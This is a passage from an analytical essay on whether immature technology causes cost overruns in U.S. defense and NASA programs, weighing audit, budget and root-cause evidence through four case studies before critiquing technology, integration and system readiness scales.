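A manager can use the link between low readiness and delay to set a schedule margin without knowing why the link exists. But an official who hopes to prevent overruns by refusing immature technology needs to know whether the immaturity causes them. If something else causes both, refusing the technology won't save money.

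The auditors' case for a strict gate has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Immature technology brings surprises.
2. A surprise costs more after a program has committed to full development.
3. Therefore a stricter gate would lower cost growth.

### Testing the argument

Hardly anyone disputes that immature technology brings surprises, but people disagree about how much of the typical overrun it causes. One example is a pair of Army systems that warn aircraft of approaching missiles and jam them. *Root Cause Analysis for the ATIRCM/CMWS Program* found that neither system was mature enough when it passed the equivalent of Milestone B in 1996, and that the resulting technical problems greatly increased engineering costs. It also found a second cause, which was that the two systems together weighed far more than the requirements allowed.

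The Navy ordered three batches of its Remote Minehunting System even after tests had revealed that it was unreliable. Production then stopped for five years while engineers worked on the problem. The unit cost rose 85 percent over the 2006 baseline. In a 2012 briefing, *Decisions Made During Program Execution as a Root Cause of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, David McNicol attributed 22 of those 85 percentage points to the production gap and repair program. McNicol is an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon.

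Some overruns, however, occur only because the original estimate was too low. Suppose a vehicle was always going to cost $3 billion and its sponsor wrote down $2 billion. The program will show a 50 percent overrun, but the army will pay about what it would have paid under an honest estimate. McNicol accepts much of this argument in a longer study, *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2018). He argues that the low estimate adds cost through the adjustments the department must make to find the missing $1 billion.

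The two premises alone don't show that a stricter gate will lower costs. It will do so only if the grades are accurate, officials act on them, and maturing the technology beforehand costs less than fixing it afterwards. Sponsors must also be unable to offset the stricter rule by being more optimistic about something else. The audits didn't test any of these conditions.

### Why immaturity and overruns might go together anyway

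Ambitious programs are more likely to need new technology, and they are also harder in other ways, so an auditor could blame immature technology for overruns it didn't cause. Suppose 20 ambitious programs each overrun by 40 percent and 20 modest ones each overrun by 5 percent, whatever the state of their technology. If 16 of the ambitious programs and 4 of the modest ones start with immature technology, the immature group overruns by an average of 33 percent and the mature group by 12 percent. The 21-point gap is in the range that GAO reported for real programs, but in this example maturing the technology would not reduce the overruns.

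Lorell, Payne and Mehta (2017) found evidence of this pattern in a RAND study, *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth*, which compared six Air Force programs that had extreme cost growth with four that had little. The six tended to be much larger, more complex and more challenging. Three of the four low-growth programs also had smaller estimated development costs at Milestone B than the extreme ones. Because the researchers chose only ten programs, and chose them by outcome, they couldn't separate the effect of new technology from the effects of size and complexity. They recommended splitting large programs into simpler parts where possible, which would reduce all three.

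Optimistic sponsors could produce the same correlation. A sponsor who believes that a new engine will soon work is also likely to believe that it will be cheap. The program then starts with an immature engine and a low estimate, and when it overruns, people blame the engine even though the estimate was too low from the start. Inflated readiness grades, by contrast, would make the link between immaturity and overruns look weaker than it is.

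Measured cost growth also depends on when the baseline is set. Suppose a satellite eventually costs $3 billion. Its managers estimate $2 billion at first, and $2.4 billion two years later, after testing its sensor. If they set the baseline at the first estimate, the program overruns by 50 percent. If they wait for the sensor tests, it overruns by 25 percent. A gate that made every program wait could therefore halve measured cost growth without reducing spending. To find out whether the gate saved money, an auditor would have to count all spending from the start of technology development, including the cost of waiting.

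The remaining explanation is budget pressure. When money is short, a program with an honest cost estimate may lose funding to one with an optimistic estimate. GAO also blames the budget process, but mainly because it makes programs secure money before they know what they need. McNicol has tested the effect of tight budgets using a much larger sample than GAO had for its comparisons.

### Tight budgets and the reforms of 1969

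In *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2022), McNicol studied 156 completed programs that had passed Milestone B or its earlier equivalent between fiscal 1965 and 2009. He divided those years into "bust" periods, when programs competed hard for money, and "boom" periods, when money was easier to get. He measured how much each program's unit cost had grown, adjusting for inflation and changes in the number of units bought.

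| Budget cycle | Average growth for programs approved in the bust | Average growth for programs approved in the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

The same department reviewed both groups under broadly similar procedures, so the general difficulty of forecasting doesn't easily explain the difference. In McNicol's explanation, a program manager learns that the program won't win funding at its realistic cost. The manager can lower the estimate without changing the weapon by assuming a lighter aircraft, a faster production rate, fewer tests or less new software. McNicol says the manager can also stretch assumptions about how mature the technologies are.

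McNicol then used a regression to separate the budget's influence from that of other factors. Programs approved in a boom had 22.7 percentage points less cost growth. High-priority programs, which are less likely to lose their funding, had 16.2 points less. If either factor made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that strong about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive. The model accounts for only a quarter of the variation between programs. It includes no measure of technology readiness, so readiness could explain part of the rest.

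The budget at approval is also only a partial explanation. In the 2018 study, programs approved in a bust and completed before it ended had only slightly more cost growth than programs approved in a boom. Most of the growth occurred in programs that began in a bust and continued into a boom. Some of these programs may have used the new money to pay for work their original estimates had left out. Others may have added capabilities the military couldn't afford before. Only the first kind of growth is evidence of a dishonest or careless baseline.

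McNicol's own estimates of how much growth was built into the baseline also differ. In 2018, he attributed about 21 of the 37 percentage points of growth in programs from the 1987–2002 bust to errors in the baseline. In 2022, using the regression and a longer period, he estimated 11.7 points for programs approved in busts, just under a third of the average growth. The second estimate leaves more of the growth to be explained by later decisions and mistakes.

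His studies also contain some of the best evidence for a gate. In 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, introduced a "fly before you buy" policy, which required programs to spend longer reducing risk and maturing critical technologies before full development. Average cost growth was about 74 percent for programs approved from 1965 to 1969 and about half that under Packard's rules. The improvement came mostly from fewer extreme overruns, as one would expect if the gate caught the worst cases.

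But Packard changed the contracts at the same time. His predecessors had favored putting development, production and some later support into a single fixed-price contract, so companies had to set a price for building weapons before designing them. Packard ended that practice, and McNicol credits this change alone with a substantial part of the improvement. Because the two reforms happened together, their effects are hard to separate.

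The many policy changes between 1980 and 2009 made no further measurable difference to cost growth. The sample includes only a few years of approvals under the technology test that Congress enacted in the fiscal 2006 defense act, so it doesn't settle whether that test worked. But the result suggests that adding requirements to an existing review has less effect than creating the review did.

McNicol's account of the manager's problem suggests why. Suppose a weapon will realistically cost $10 billion, but the service has room for only $8 billion, so the manager needs to remove $2 billion from the estimate. If a strict readiness test prevents the manager from removing it all by assuming that an immature radar will need little further work, the manager can assume a higher production rate instead. The program still starts with an $8 billion estimate and overruns it by 25 percent. The test would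 lower cost growth only if the manager ran out of other assumptions to stretch, or if officials refused to approve the program.

Officials have seldom refused approval. Among the programs McNicol studied, the last explicit denial of Milestone B approval was in the early 1990s, although officials also delayed programs or demanded changes. He describes an earlier study with full records for 25 programs, including an independent cost estimate for each. Cost came up as an issue in only eight of the reviews, and officials accepted the service's own estimate in five of those. At most three of the 25 programs had to change their plans or funding. Officials who rarely act on an independent cost estimate may not act on an independent readiness grade either.

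### What the official investigations blamed

Since 2009, the law has required the Pentagon to find the root cause of every critical Nunn–McCurdy breach. Gary Bliss, director of the office responsible, summarized its results for 2010 to 2016 in *Performance Assessments and Root Cause Analyses* (2017). The summary covers 20 programs, including five that the office chose to investigate without being legally required to. A program could have more than one root cause.

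| Cause | Programs |
|---|---|
| Poor management by the government or contractor | 10 |
| Unrealistic baseline for cost or schedule | 6 |
| Change in the number of units bought | 4 |
| Unexpected design, engineering, manufacturing or integration problems | 3 |
| Immature technology, or excessive manufacturing or integration risk | 2 |
| Unrealistic performance expectations | 2 |
| Inadequate or unstable funding | 0 |
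| Other causes, at the start or later | 6 entries |

Immature technology was therefore a root cause in at most two of the 20 programs. Even if every unexpected engineering problem also began with an immature technology, the total would be no more than five. If immature technology were the main reason for severe overruns, investigators should have found it more often.

But the categories overlap, and investigators had to decide how far back to trace each problem. In the missile-warning case, they concluded that wrong judgments about maturity had led to unrealistic estimates. One analyst could classify that as immature technology and another as an unrealistic baseline. The zero for inadequate funding is just as hard to interpret. McNicol's theory requires only that a program's manager feared losing the competition at the start, not that the program later ran short of money, and the table has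 no category for that fear.

Immature technology was either the biggest cause of the F-35 fighter's cost breach or a minor one, depending on how the cost of its redesign is classified. The aircraft's unit cost had risen 57 percent over the Milestone B baseline when it breached the limit. McNicol's 2012 briefing attributes 26 of those points to redesign, the largest share, 14 to the wrong inflation rates, and 6 to an underestimate of the aircraft's weight. McNicol considers it arguable that the redesign began with a misjudgment of how mature the program was, along with the difficulty of fitting three versions of the aircraft into one common design. Neither of two separate investigations could assign the cost of the redesign to a root cause.

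RAND's earlier *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* used Pentagon cost reports to sort the cost growth of 35 mature programs by cause. It attributed more than two thirds of the growth to government decisions, most of which changed the number of units, the requirements or the schedule. It counted errors in estimating and scheduling separately. On this evidence, a gate that removed every technical surprise would still leave most of the cost growth.

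But a decision can be a response to a technical problem. If a new radar doubles the price of a ship and the Navy then orders fewer ships, the record will show a decision to buy fewer. Bliss's office treated a change in quantity as a root cause only if it came from outside the acquisition system, such as from a new threat. It found that in about half of the cases the change was due to something within the system's control. So RAND's two thirds is an upper limit on the share unrelated to how the program began, and the true share could be much lower.

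These investigations explain individual overruns, but none included a comparison group. Bliss's office examined mostly programs that had already failed a cost test, so its figures can't show how many programs with immature technology stayed within budget. GAO's averages do include a comparison group, but they don't explain why each program went over budget. Four well-known programs help show what each kind of evidence can miss.

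### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the Army's attempt to replace much of its heavy equipment with a family of lighter vehicles, drones, sensors and weapons linked by a wireless network. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin, Axelband and colleagues, 2012) calls it the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had planned. The Army wanted vehicles light enough to fly in a medium transport aircraft. They would have less armor than a tank, so their crews would have to survive by finding the enemy first, using a network that depended on software and radios nobody had built.

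The program entered full development in May 2003 with an estimated cost of about $91 billion. Nearly two years later, after the Army had invested $4.6 billion, GAO told Congress that only one of more than 50 technologies was mature and that the requirements were still not firm. GAO normally counted a technology as mature only at TRL 7, so more of them might have passed at TRL 6. Even so, GAO expected the program to take until 2008 to learn what it should have known when development began.

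According to a news story, *Report Army Future Combat in Peril Generals Knew All Along* (2004), Army officials acknowledged to GAO that the program had not really been ready for development when they approved it, but they believed approval was necessary to create "irreversible momentum". The Army and Boeing, one of the two main contractors, replied that they had a good plan for maturing the technology and that Congress had known about the risks. A better readiness assessment would have added little, because the officials who approved the program already knew it was not ready.

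In 2004 the Army added four years to the schedule and restored several systems it had postponed. By 2009 the cost estimate was $159 billion, 74 percent above the original estimate without adjusting for inflation. GAO thought $159 billion was unlikely to be enough. The program had spent about 60 percent of its development money, and the most expensive work before the production decision was still ahead.

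Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in 2009, and the program ended after spending roughly $18 billion. Gates objected mainly that their design didn't reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs destroyed lightly armored vehicles. Some of the other equipment went into smaller programs.

This is the strongest of the four cases for the auditors' claim, but it doesn't separate the effect of immature technology from other causes. GAO found in 2006 that the program also lacked firm requirements, a realistic cost estimate and sufficient funding. Part of the increase paid for the restored systems. Even if engineers had finished every technology on time, the Army would have had a network of light vehicles designed for a different kind of war from the one it was fighting. A strict gate might still have saved most of the $18 billion, since the Army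 would have learned about roadside bombs while it waited.

### The Ford-class aircraft carrier

The Navy planned to introduce its next generation of aircraft carrier equipment gradually, over three ships, but in 2002 the Pentagon decided to put most of it into one, the *Gerald R. Ford*. The ship would use electromagnets instead of steam to launch aircraft, new arresting gear to stop them, a new radar, and weapons elevators driven by electromagnetic motors instead of cables. Admiral Michael Gilday, then the head of the Navy, said in 2021 that the ship had 23 new technologies and that this was too many to introduce at once.

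The Navy signed the main construction contract in 2008. The launch system first launched a piloted aircraft in December 2010, from a test site on land, and the arresting gear didn't stop one until 2016, when the ship was nearly complete. In 2009 the Navy considered going back to steam catapults. It could still have done so, but the contract had made the change much more expensive. Shipbuilders had already begun work on a design with no steam lines to the flight deck, so switching would have meant more redesign and delay.

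The ship's estimated procurement cost rose from $10.5 billion in the fiscal 2008 budget to $13.3 billion, a 27 percent increase before adjusting for inflation. The shipyard delivered it in May 2017, almost two years late. None of its 11 weapons elevators worked then, and the Navy didn't have all of them in service until December 2021. In tests reported for fiscal 2020, the launch system had a serious failure about once in 181 launches, when the requirement was no more than once in 4,166. The arresting gear failed about once in 48 landings, when the requirement was no more than once in 16,500. The carrier made its first full-length deployment in 2023.

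The new equipment clearly caused much of the delay in getting a usable ship. Its share of the cost increase is less certain, because the *Ford* was also the first ship of its class, and the shipyard had trouble with late materials and out-of-order work. But the 27 percent overrun understates what the immature technology cost, because the $13.3 billion leaves out roughly $5 billion of research and development for the class, which includes much of the cost of maturing the equipment.

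In 2025 the Navy also postponed delivery of the second carrier, the *John F. Kennedy*, from July 2025 to March 2027 so that the shipyard could finish work on the arresting gear and elevators. The usual difficulty of building the first ship of a class doesn't explain this delay. Of the four programs, the Ford class comes closest to showing that specific immature technologies caused specific delays.

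### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA did for the Webb telescope almost exactly what the auditors recommend. The telescope needed a folding mirror made of 18 segments, a sunshield the size of a tennis court and detectors that work at extremely low temperatures. NASA spent heavily on such technologies before committing to the project. By early 2007 it had judged that all ten critical technologies had reached TRL 6, more than a year before it confirmed the project in July 2008.

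At confirmation, NASA set a baseline of $4.96 billion and a launch date of June 2014 for the James Webb Space Telescope. In 2010 an independent panel led by the engineer John Casani found that the telescope would cost at least $6.5 billion. The panel attributed the problem to budgeting and management and judged the technical work good. The budget presented at confirmation wasn't based on a current estimate of the remaining work, left out known problems, and held too little money in reserve. Managers therefore had to postpone tasks each year, which made them more expensive.

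NASA replanned the project in 2011 at $8.8 billion, with a launch in 2018. More problems arose during assembly and testing. Workers damaged valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and engineers found after an acoustic test that fasteners had come loose from the sunshield's cover. A review board estimated in 2018 that human errors had added about $600 million and a year and a half of delay. The telescope launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $9.7 billion, 95 percent over the original baseline.

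More than four fifths of that increase was already in the 2011 plan, before the mistakes in testing. Webb shows that mature technology doesn't protect a program from a bad estimate, but the early technology work wasn't necessarily wasted. The telescope, which nobody could have gone to repair, unfolded in space without a serious failure. Without that work, Webb might have had the same poor budget and mirrors that didn't focus.

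A defender of readiness levels could reply that the technology wasn't fully mature. The cooler for one of the instruments, for example, fell well behind schedule after it had reached TRL 6. The sunshield's parts had each passed their tests before anyone had folded, shaken and opened the complete flight version, and this kind of integration risk is hard to record in a single grade. But if defenders can make the test for maturity stricter after every overrun, no overrun could count against the theory that immature technology causes overruns.

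### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile the United States keeps in underground silos across the Great Plains. Boeing and Northrop Grumman worked on competing designs from 2017, in the phase meant for maturing technology. Boeing withdrew in 2019, leaving Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020, at an estimated total cost of about $78 billion in 2020 dollars.

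In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical Nunn–McCurdy breach. The Pentagon's review that July raised the estimate to $140.9 billion, up 81 percent. Most of the increase came from the ground facilities and converting them, not from the missile. The Air Force had to replace or rebuild hundreds of silos, their control centers and the communication lines between them, but it had assumed it could reuse much of what the military built in the 1960s. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that in hindsight officials had known too little about the ground segment in 2020 to estimate its cost well. In 2025 the Air Force concluded that most of the silos would have to be new.

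A technology readiness assessment would probably have missed this. Digging a silo and pouring concrete are familiar techniques, so they don't count as novel and aren't listed as critical technologies. The work was uncertain because of the number of silos, the condition of the old sites and the need to keep the existing missiles on alert. A survey of a few silos might have revealed more than another missile test. Work that NASA would class as "standard engineering" can carry most of a program's financial risk.

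Sentinel survived because the Pentagon certified that it was essential and had no cheaper adequate alternative. The Pentagon also rescinded the program's Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring, as the law normally requires. GAO found in 2025 that Sentinel accounted for over $36 billion of that year's $49.3 billion increase in the combined cost estimates for 30 major programs. GAO's July 2026 assessment still lists it among the Air Force's major programs. The Air Force planned to complete the restructuring and obtain a new Milestone B approval by the end of 2026, and to put the first missiles into service in the early 2030s.

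### Separating cause from selection

| Program | Technology at commitment | Cost estimate then | Later cost | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems | Few technologies mature | $91 billion | $159 billion | 74% |
| *Gerald R. Ford* | Launch and arresting systems not yet proven with aircraft | $10.5 billion | $13.3 billion | 27% |
| Webb telescope | All critical technologies at TRL 6 | $4.96 billion | $9.7 billion | 95% |
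| Sentinel | Three years of technology work on the missile, but ground facilities poorly understood | $78 billion | $141 billion | 81% |

Only Sentinel's figures are adjusted for inflation, and the *Ford*'s leave out research, so the percentages can't be used to rank the programs. They still rule out a simple version of the auditors' claim. Webb overran badly with mature technology, and most of Sentinel's growth came from work that involved little new technology. Officials approved a baseline in all four programs without knowing something important, but only in Future Combat Systems and the Ford class was the main unknown whether new technology would work.

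These programs are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often immature technology leads to trouble. Researchers could start to find out by combining two kinds of existing data. McNicol's data cover cost growth, budget conditions, priority and duration for 156 programs, but not readiness levels. GAO has readiness levels, but its best statistical test covered only 17 programs, too few to adjust for other factors. Adding each program's starting readiness level to McNicol's data would show whether readiness still predicts cost growth among programs of similar size approved under similar budget conditions.

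The result would also help to separate the explanations. If sponsors accept immature technology because money is tight, then including readiness in the analysis should shrink the apparent effect of the budget. Tight budgets would then cause overruns partly by leading sponsors to accept immature technology, which a gate could prevent. If readiness stopped mattering once researchers accounted for size and complexity, the auditors' averages would mostly reflect how ambitious the programs were. The Pentagon endorsed the scale only in 2001, so for most of the 156 programs someone would have to reconstruct the levels from old test reports, preferably without knowing how the program turned out.

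Comparing technologies within a single program would avoid some of these problems. A ship's new radar and its new elevators have the same sponsor, budget and approval date. If the less mature technologies regularly overran their own estimates by more, neither budget pressure nor an optimistic sponsor could explain the difference. The less mature technologies might still be harder to finish, so assessors would also need to rate the difficulty of the remaining work at the start. Programs would have to record costs separately for each critical technology.

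A weaker Milestone B test took effect in December 2024, which gives researchers another comparison. If the old certification restrained costs, programs approved under the new rule should have larger overruns. But Congress and the Pentagon have changed several other rules since then, few programs pass Milestone B in any year, and a typical program takes more than a decade to finish. Researchers could not expect a clear answer before the late 2030s, and then only if someone records the readiness levels now.

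## What a single readiness number leaves out

A TRL doesn't record how much work a technology still requires, which matters when comparing two immature ones. It also doesn't record whether a component works with the components around it or whether a factory can make it in quantity. Engineers have proposed a separate scale for each of these, and some have tried to combine the scales into one grade for a whole system. The separate scales are useful, but the best-known combined grade has a mathematical flaw.

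### How hard the next step will be

One technology at TRL 4 may need only a routine test in a cold chamber, while another needs a material nobody has ever made. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, proposed a companion scale that distinguishes them by how much difficulty engineers expect in maturing each one. Degree I means very little difficulty, and higher degrees mean more.

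Some agencies already use the consultant James Bilbro's more detailed method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, alongside the TRL. *A comprehensive overview of techniques for measuring system readiness* (Bilbro and Yang, 2009) describes it as a set of questions in five areas: design and analysis, manufacturing, software development, testing, and operations. Engineers judge the risk largely by asking whether the developers have done this kind of work before. A company that has made rubber parts for the Arctic would therefore get a better rating for the ice vehicle's tracks than one that has supplied only ski resorts, even though the tracks are at TRL 4 in both cases.

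NASA's engineering handbook makes this method the second half of a technology assessment, after the TRL. But *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that, according to NASA staff, the agency had no standard process for estimating the effort to reach the next level. Estimates of difficulty are also harder to check than readiness levels, because an assessor can ask for the test report behind a TRL but can't confirm that the next step is easy until someone has taken it.

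### Whether the parts work together

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two pieces of technology used different units, one metric and one English. Engineers had evaluated each piece independently, so a good grade for each would not have revealed the mismatch. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) uses the case to argue for grading connections as well as parts. The paper's integration readiness level (IRL) grades one connection between two parts.

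| IRL | What engineers have established |
|---|---|
| 1 | What medium will connect the two parts |
| 2 | The parts can influence each other through it |
| 3 | They share a common language and can exchange data that both can interpret |
| 4 | The data received are the data sent, and there is a way to check |
| 5 | At least one part can start, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | The parts can specify, label and translate what they exchange, including its units |
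| 7 | The connection meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability |
| 8 | It works in a demonstration of the whole system |
| 9 | It has worked on real missions |

According to Sauser and colleagues, many failed integrations never get past level 3 because engineers assume that two parts that can exchange data are fully integrated. A link whose two ends use different units has not reached level 6. In an earlier study, members of the same group applied the scale to the orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and found that using it would have drawn attention to the weak connections. The result is encouraging, although they already knew how each case had turned out.

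Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense*, an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, objects that these definitions concentrate on information technology and neglect mechanical, thermal and electrical connections. The current version is broader. Popovich (2025), in *The TRA Tool*, lists level 4 as validation in a laboratory, level 5 as validation in a relevant environment, and level 6 as end-to-end validation in a relevant environment. Popovich, a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, still doubts that one number can describe a connection that involves several kinds of engineering. For example, the mount for the ice vehicle's radar has to carry weight, conduct heat and absorb vibration, and it might do two of these well and the third badly.

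Grading connections also takes more work than grading parts. Seven parts can have up to 21 connections, and 20 parts can have up to 190.

### Whether a factory can make it

A manufacturing readiness level (MRL) measures how close developers are to producing a technology in the required quantity. On the ten-level scale, developers at MRL 2 have identified ways to make the product, and at MRL 6 they have produced a prototype in conditions relevant to production. Ross observes that manufacturing usually lags behind the technology. For example, builders made early airplanes one at a time with equipment meant for bicycles.

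Suppose the ice radar reaches TRL 7 with an antenna that two technicians took a month to solder by hand. If the army wants 20 vehicles a month, it needs either 40 such technicians or another way to make the antenna. A new process might change how the antenna behaves in the cold, and engineers might then have to repeat some of the tests the radar passed to reach TRL 7.

Bilbro and Yang list nine supplementary scales, including ones for software, human users and organizations. A manager with several grades for each of a hundred parts will want to combine them into one number.

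### Why the levels can't be averaged

Readiness levels are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between levels. In a race, second place is ahead of third, but the gap could be a second or an hour. Similarly, the definitions don't make the step from TRL 3 to TRL 4 equal to the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7.

Data from real projects show how unequal the steps between levels can be. *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design* (Fahimian and Behdinan, 2017) lists how many years seven NASA aeronautical technologies took to climb from TRL 1 to TRL 6. The table shows three of the seven technologies.

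| Step | Fiber seal for engines | Tailless fighter | "Direct To" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| TRL 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| TRL 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| TRL 4 to 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| TRL 5 to 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.1 |

The last step took six years for the seal and about five weeks for "Direct To." The hardest step was the last one for the seal, the first for the fighter, and the one from TRL 4 to TRL 5 for "Direct To."

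An average treats the steps between readiness levels as equal. It can hide a weak part, and it can rank the less ready of two systems first. Suppose a system has six technologies at TRL 8 and one at TRL 4. The average is (6 × 8 + 4) ÷ 7, or about 7.4, but the system can't work until the technology at TRL 4 is ready. A rival system with all seven technologies at TRL 7 averages 7.0 and ranks lower, even though it meets GAO's standard for starting development and the first system doesn't.

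NASA's weakest-link rule avoids this mistake. Taking the lowest grade requires only that the levels be in order, so it is valid on an ordinal scale. But it can cause needless alarm. An engineering manager at the oil company BP told Olechowski and colleagues about new valves for a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Nobody had tested the valves under the sea, so they were at TRL 3, and under the rule so was the whole preventer. "Management gets a minor stroke," the manager said, though testing in a pressure chamber could raise the valves to TRL 5 quickly and easily. The rule correctly identified the least mature part, but to judge how worried to be, managers also needed an estimate of how hard it would be to raise that part's level.

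In *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, Conrow (2011) tried to make arithmetic on readiness levels legitimate by estimating the sizes of the steps between them. He used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items in pairs, judging how much greater one is than the other, and values are calculated from their judgments. His values for the nine levels differed from the ordinary numbers 1 to 9 by an average of 166 percent. He also fitted a smooth curve to them so that engineers could use grades between whole levels. The curve fits the nine values almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that the values are right.

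Fahimian and Behdinan object that it isn't clear how Conrow turned expert opinion into numbers, and that he assumed one set of values would suit every technology. They repeated the calculation for their seven technologies using development time instead of opinion and got seven different sets of values. Their method also has a weakness, because they had no figure for how long TRL 1 took and assumed one year for every technology. "Direct To" needed only 1.6 years for all the later steps, so the assumed year makes up more than a third of its total. Still, the raw times alone make it unlikely that one set of values would suit every technology. IEEE TEMS's *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale*, which proposes scores for the effort each step requires, recommends calibrating them for each sector from past projects.

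### Combining the grades into a system readiness level

Sauser and colleagues went further and combined TRLs and IRLs into a system readiness level (SRL) between 0 and 1. They divide every grade by 9, so that the highest possible value is 1. The calculation then uses these terms:

- tᵢ is the TRL of part i, divided by 9.
- rᵢⱼ is the IRL of the connection between parts i and j, divided by 9, or 0 if the parts aren't connected. Each part counts as fully integrated with itself, so rᵢᵢ = 1.
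- mᵢ is the number of connections part i has, including the one to itself.

The score for part i in a system of n parts is

SRLᵢ = (rᵢ₁t₁ + rᵢ₂t₂ + … + rᵢₙtₙ) ÷ mᵢ

and the SRL of the whole system is the average of these scores.

Suppose the ice vehicle's radar is at TRL 6, its steering computer is at TRL 9, and the connection between them is at IRL 3. The scaled grades are 0.667, 1 and 0.333.

- Radar: (1 × 0.667 + 0.333 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.50
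- Computer: (0.333 × 0.667 + 1 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.61
- System: (0.50 + 0.61) ÷ 2 = 0.56

Sauser and colleagues provisionally matched ranges of the score to phases of a weapon program. Scores from 0.40 to 0.59 belong to technology development, before Milestone B, and scores from 0.60 to 0.79 belong to full development. The radar and computer should therefore stay in technology development.

The method's main attraction is that it can expose a mature part with weak connections. Sauser and colleagues worked through a Navy ship system with 20 technologies, using invented grades. The whole system scored 0.76. One technology was at TRL 9, so a list of TRLs would have shown it as finished. Its own score was 0.58, a phase behind the rest, because both of its connections were only at IRL 5.

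But very different systems can receive the same score. Two parts at TRL 9 with a connection at IRL 1 score 0.56, the same as the radar and computer. The TRL 9 parts have both worked in actual operation, but engineers have done little more than choose the medium that will join them. In the ice vehicle, the radar still needs a test in real use. A manager who sees only 0.56 can't tell whether the remaining work is to connect the parts or to test one of them.

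### Kujawski's objection and the defenders' reply

Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer then at the Naval Postgraduate School, rejected the whole calculation in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (2010). He argued that grades that show only order can't be meaningfully multiplied and added. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), he called these operations "meaningless" and warned that the score could harm a program.

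The numbers on an ordinal scale only show order, so they can be replaced with any other numbers in the same order. A sound ranking should not change when they are. Suppose an official compares two designs, each with two parts. Design A has mature parts and a poor connection, and design B has less mature parts and a better connection. The official first uses the ordinary numbers. A colleague then argues that most integration work comes after integration readiness level (IRL) 4, so IRL 4 should count as 2 instead of 4, with the levels below it reduced to keep the order.

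| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| TRL of both parts | 8 | 6 |
| IRL of the connection | 4 | 7 |
| SRL with the ordinary labels | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SRL if IRL 4 counts as 2 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

With the ordinary labels, design A ranks higher than design B, and only A falls in the range for full development. With the new labels, B ranks higher. No one has run a new test or changed a part, and the levels are in the same order, so the ranking depends on the choice of labels.

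Kujawski's own example also shows that a system's score can rise when a dangerous connection hasn't improved. He took three parts at TRLs 9, 6 and 6, with the first and second connected at IRL 1 and the second and third at IRL 7. The system scored 0.52. When he added a fully proven connection between the first and third parts, the score rose to 0.58, although the first and second were still connected at IRL 1. The third part's own score rose to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its TRL of 6 would give by itself.

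Sauser and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They compared the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordered grades into numbers and averages them. They accepted that it would be wrong to compare two different systems' scores, just as it is hard to compare a physics student's average with a biology student's. They also said managers should look at the scores of the separate parts as well as the overall score. When Kujawski sent Sauser his criticisms, Sauser replied that the method "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders" and offered to put Kujawski in touch with them. Kujawski reported that he asked for the contacts but never got them.

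The comparison with school grades is weak. Kujawski pointed out that a grade average doesn't multiply grades together, and that in some countries a student who fails an essential subject can't advance, however good the other grades are. A critical technology is like an essential subject. Satisfied customers don't show that the arithmetic is right either, because a program could benefit from discussing every part and connection, whatever formula its engineers used afterwards.

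The SRL's defenders have a stronger case when they use it only to track one system over time. If the design stays the same and no grade falls, the SRL can't fall either, whatever labels anyone chooses. A rising score is therefore a valid sign of progress, though the size of the rise means little. But Sauser and colleagues also recommended the SRL for choosing between technologies, where different labels can reverse the ranking.

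Other researchers have tried to repair the formula. London, Holzer and colleagues (2014), in *Incidence matrix approach for calculating readiness levels*, call the inaccurate assessments that the arithmetic can produce "readiness reversals". They modeled four methods on several system layouts and found that their own produced fewer reversals. McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, set out four properties that a sound method should have and found that tropical algebra has them. Tropical algebra replaces the sum of a set of numbers with the smallest or largest of them, so it resembles the weakest-link rule. They left to later research whether a usable score could be built on it.

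Ross's version adds manufacturing. He multiplies each part's TRL by two fractions, one for its manufacturing and one for its connections, and averages the results. Each fraction is the level the part has reached divided by the level its stage of research requires. In one of his examples, three parts in applied research have TRLs of 3, 2 and 4. Their connections are on target, but the first part is at MRL 2 when it should be at MRL 3. Its score therefore falls from 3 to 2, which lowers the system's score from 3 to 2.7. A manager can see from this drop that manufacturing needs money before the technology goes further.

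Citing Kujawski, Ross wants to prevent a mature part from hiding an immature one. His formula keeps each part's score from rising above its TRL, as long as neither the manufacturing fraction nor the connection fraction exceeds 1, but it then averages the scores. If manufacturing and connections are all on target, six technologies at TRL 8 and one at TRL 4 score 7.4 overall.

### What users of the scale found missing

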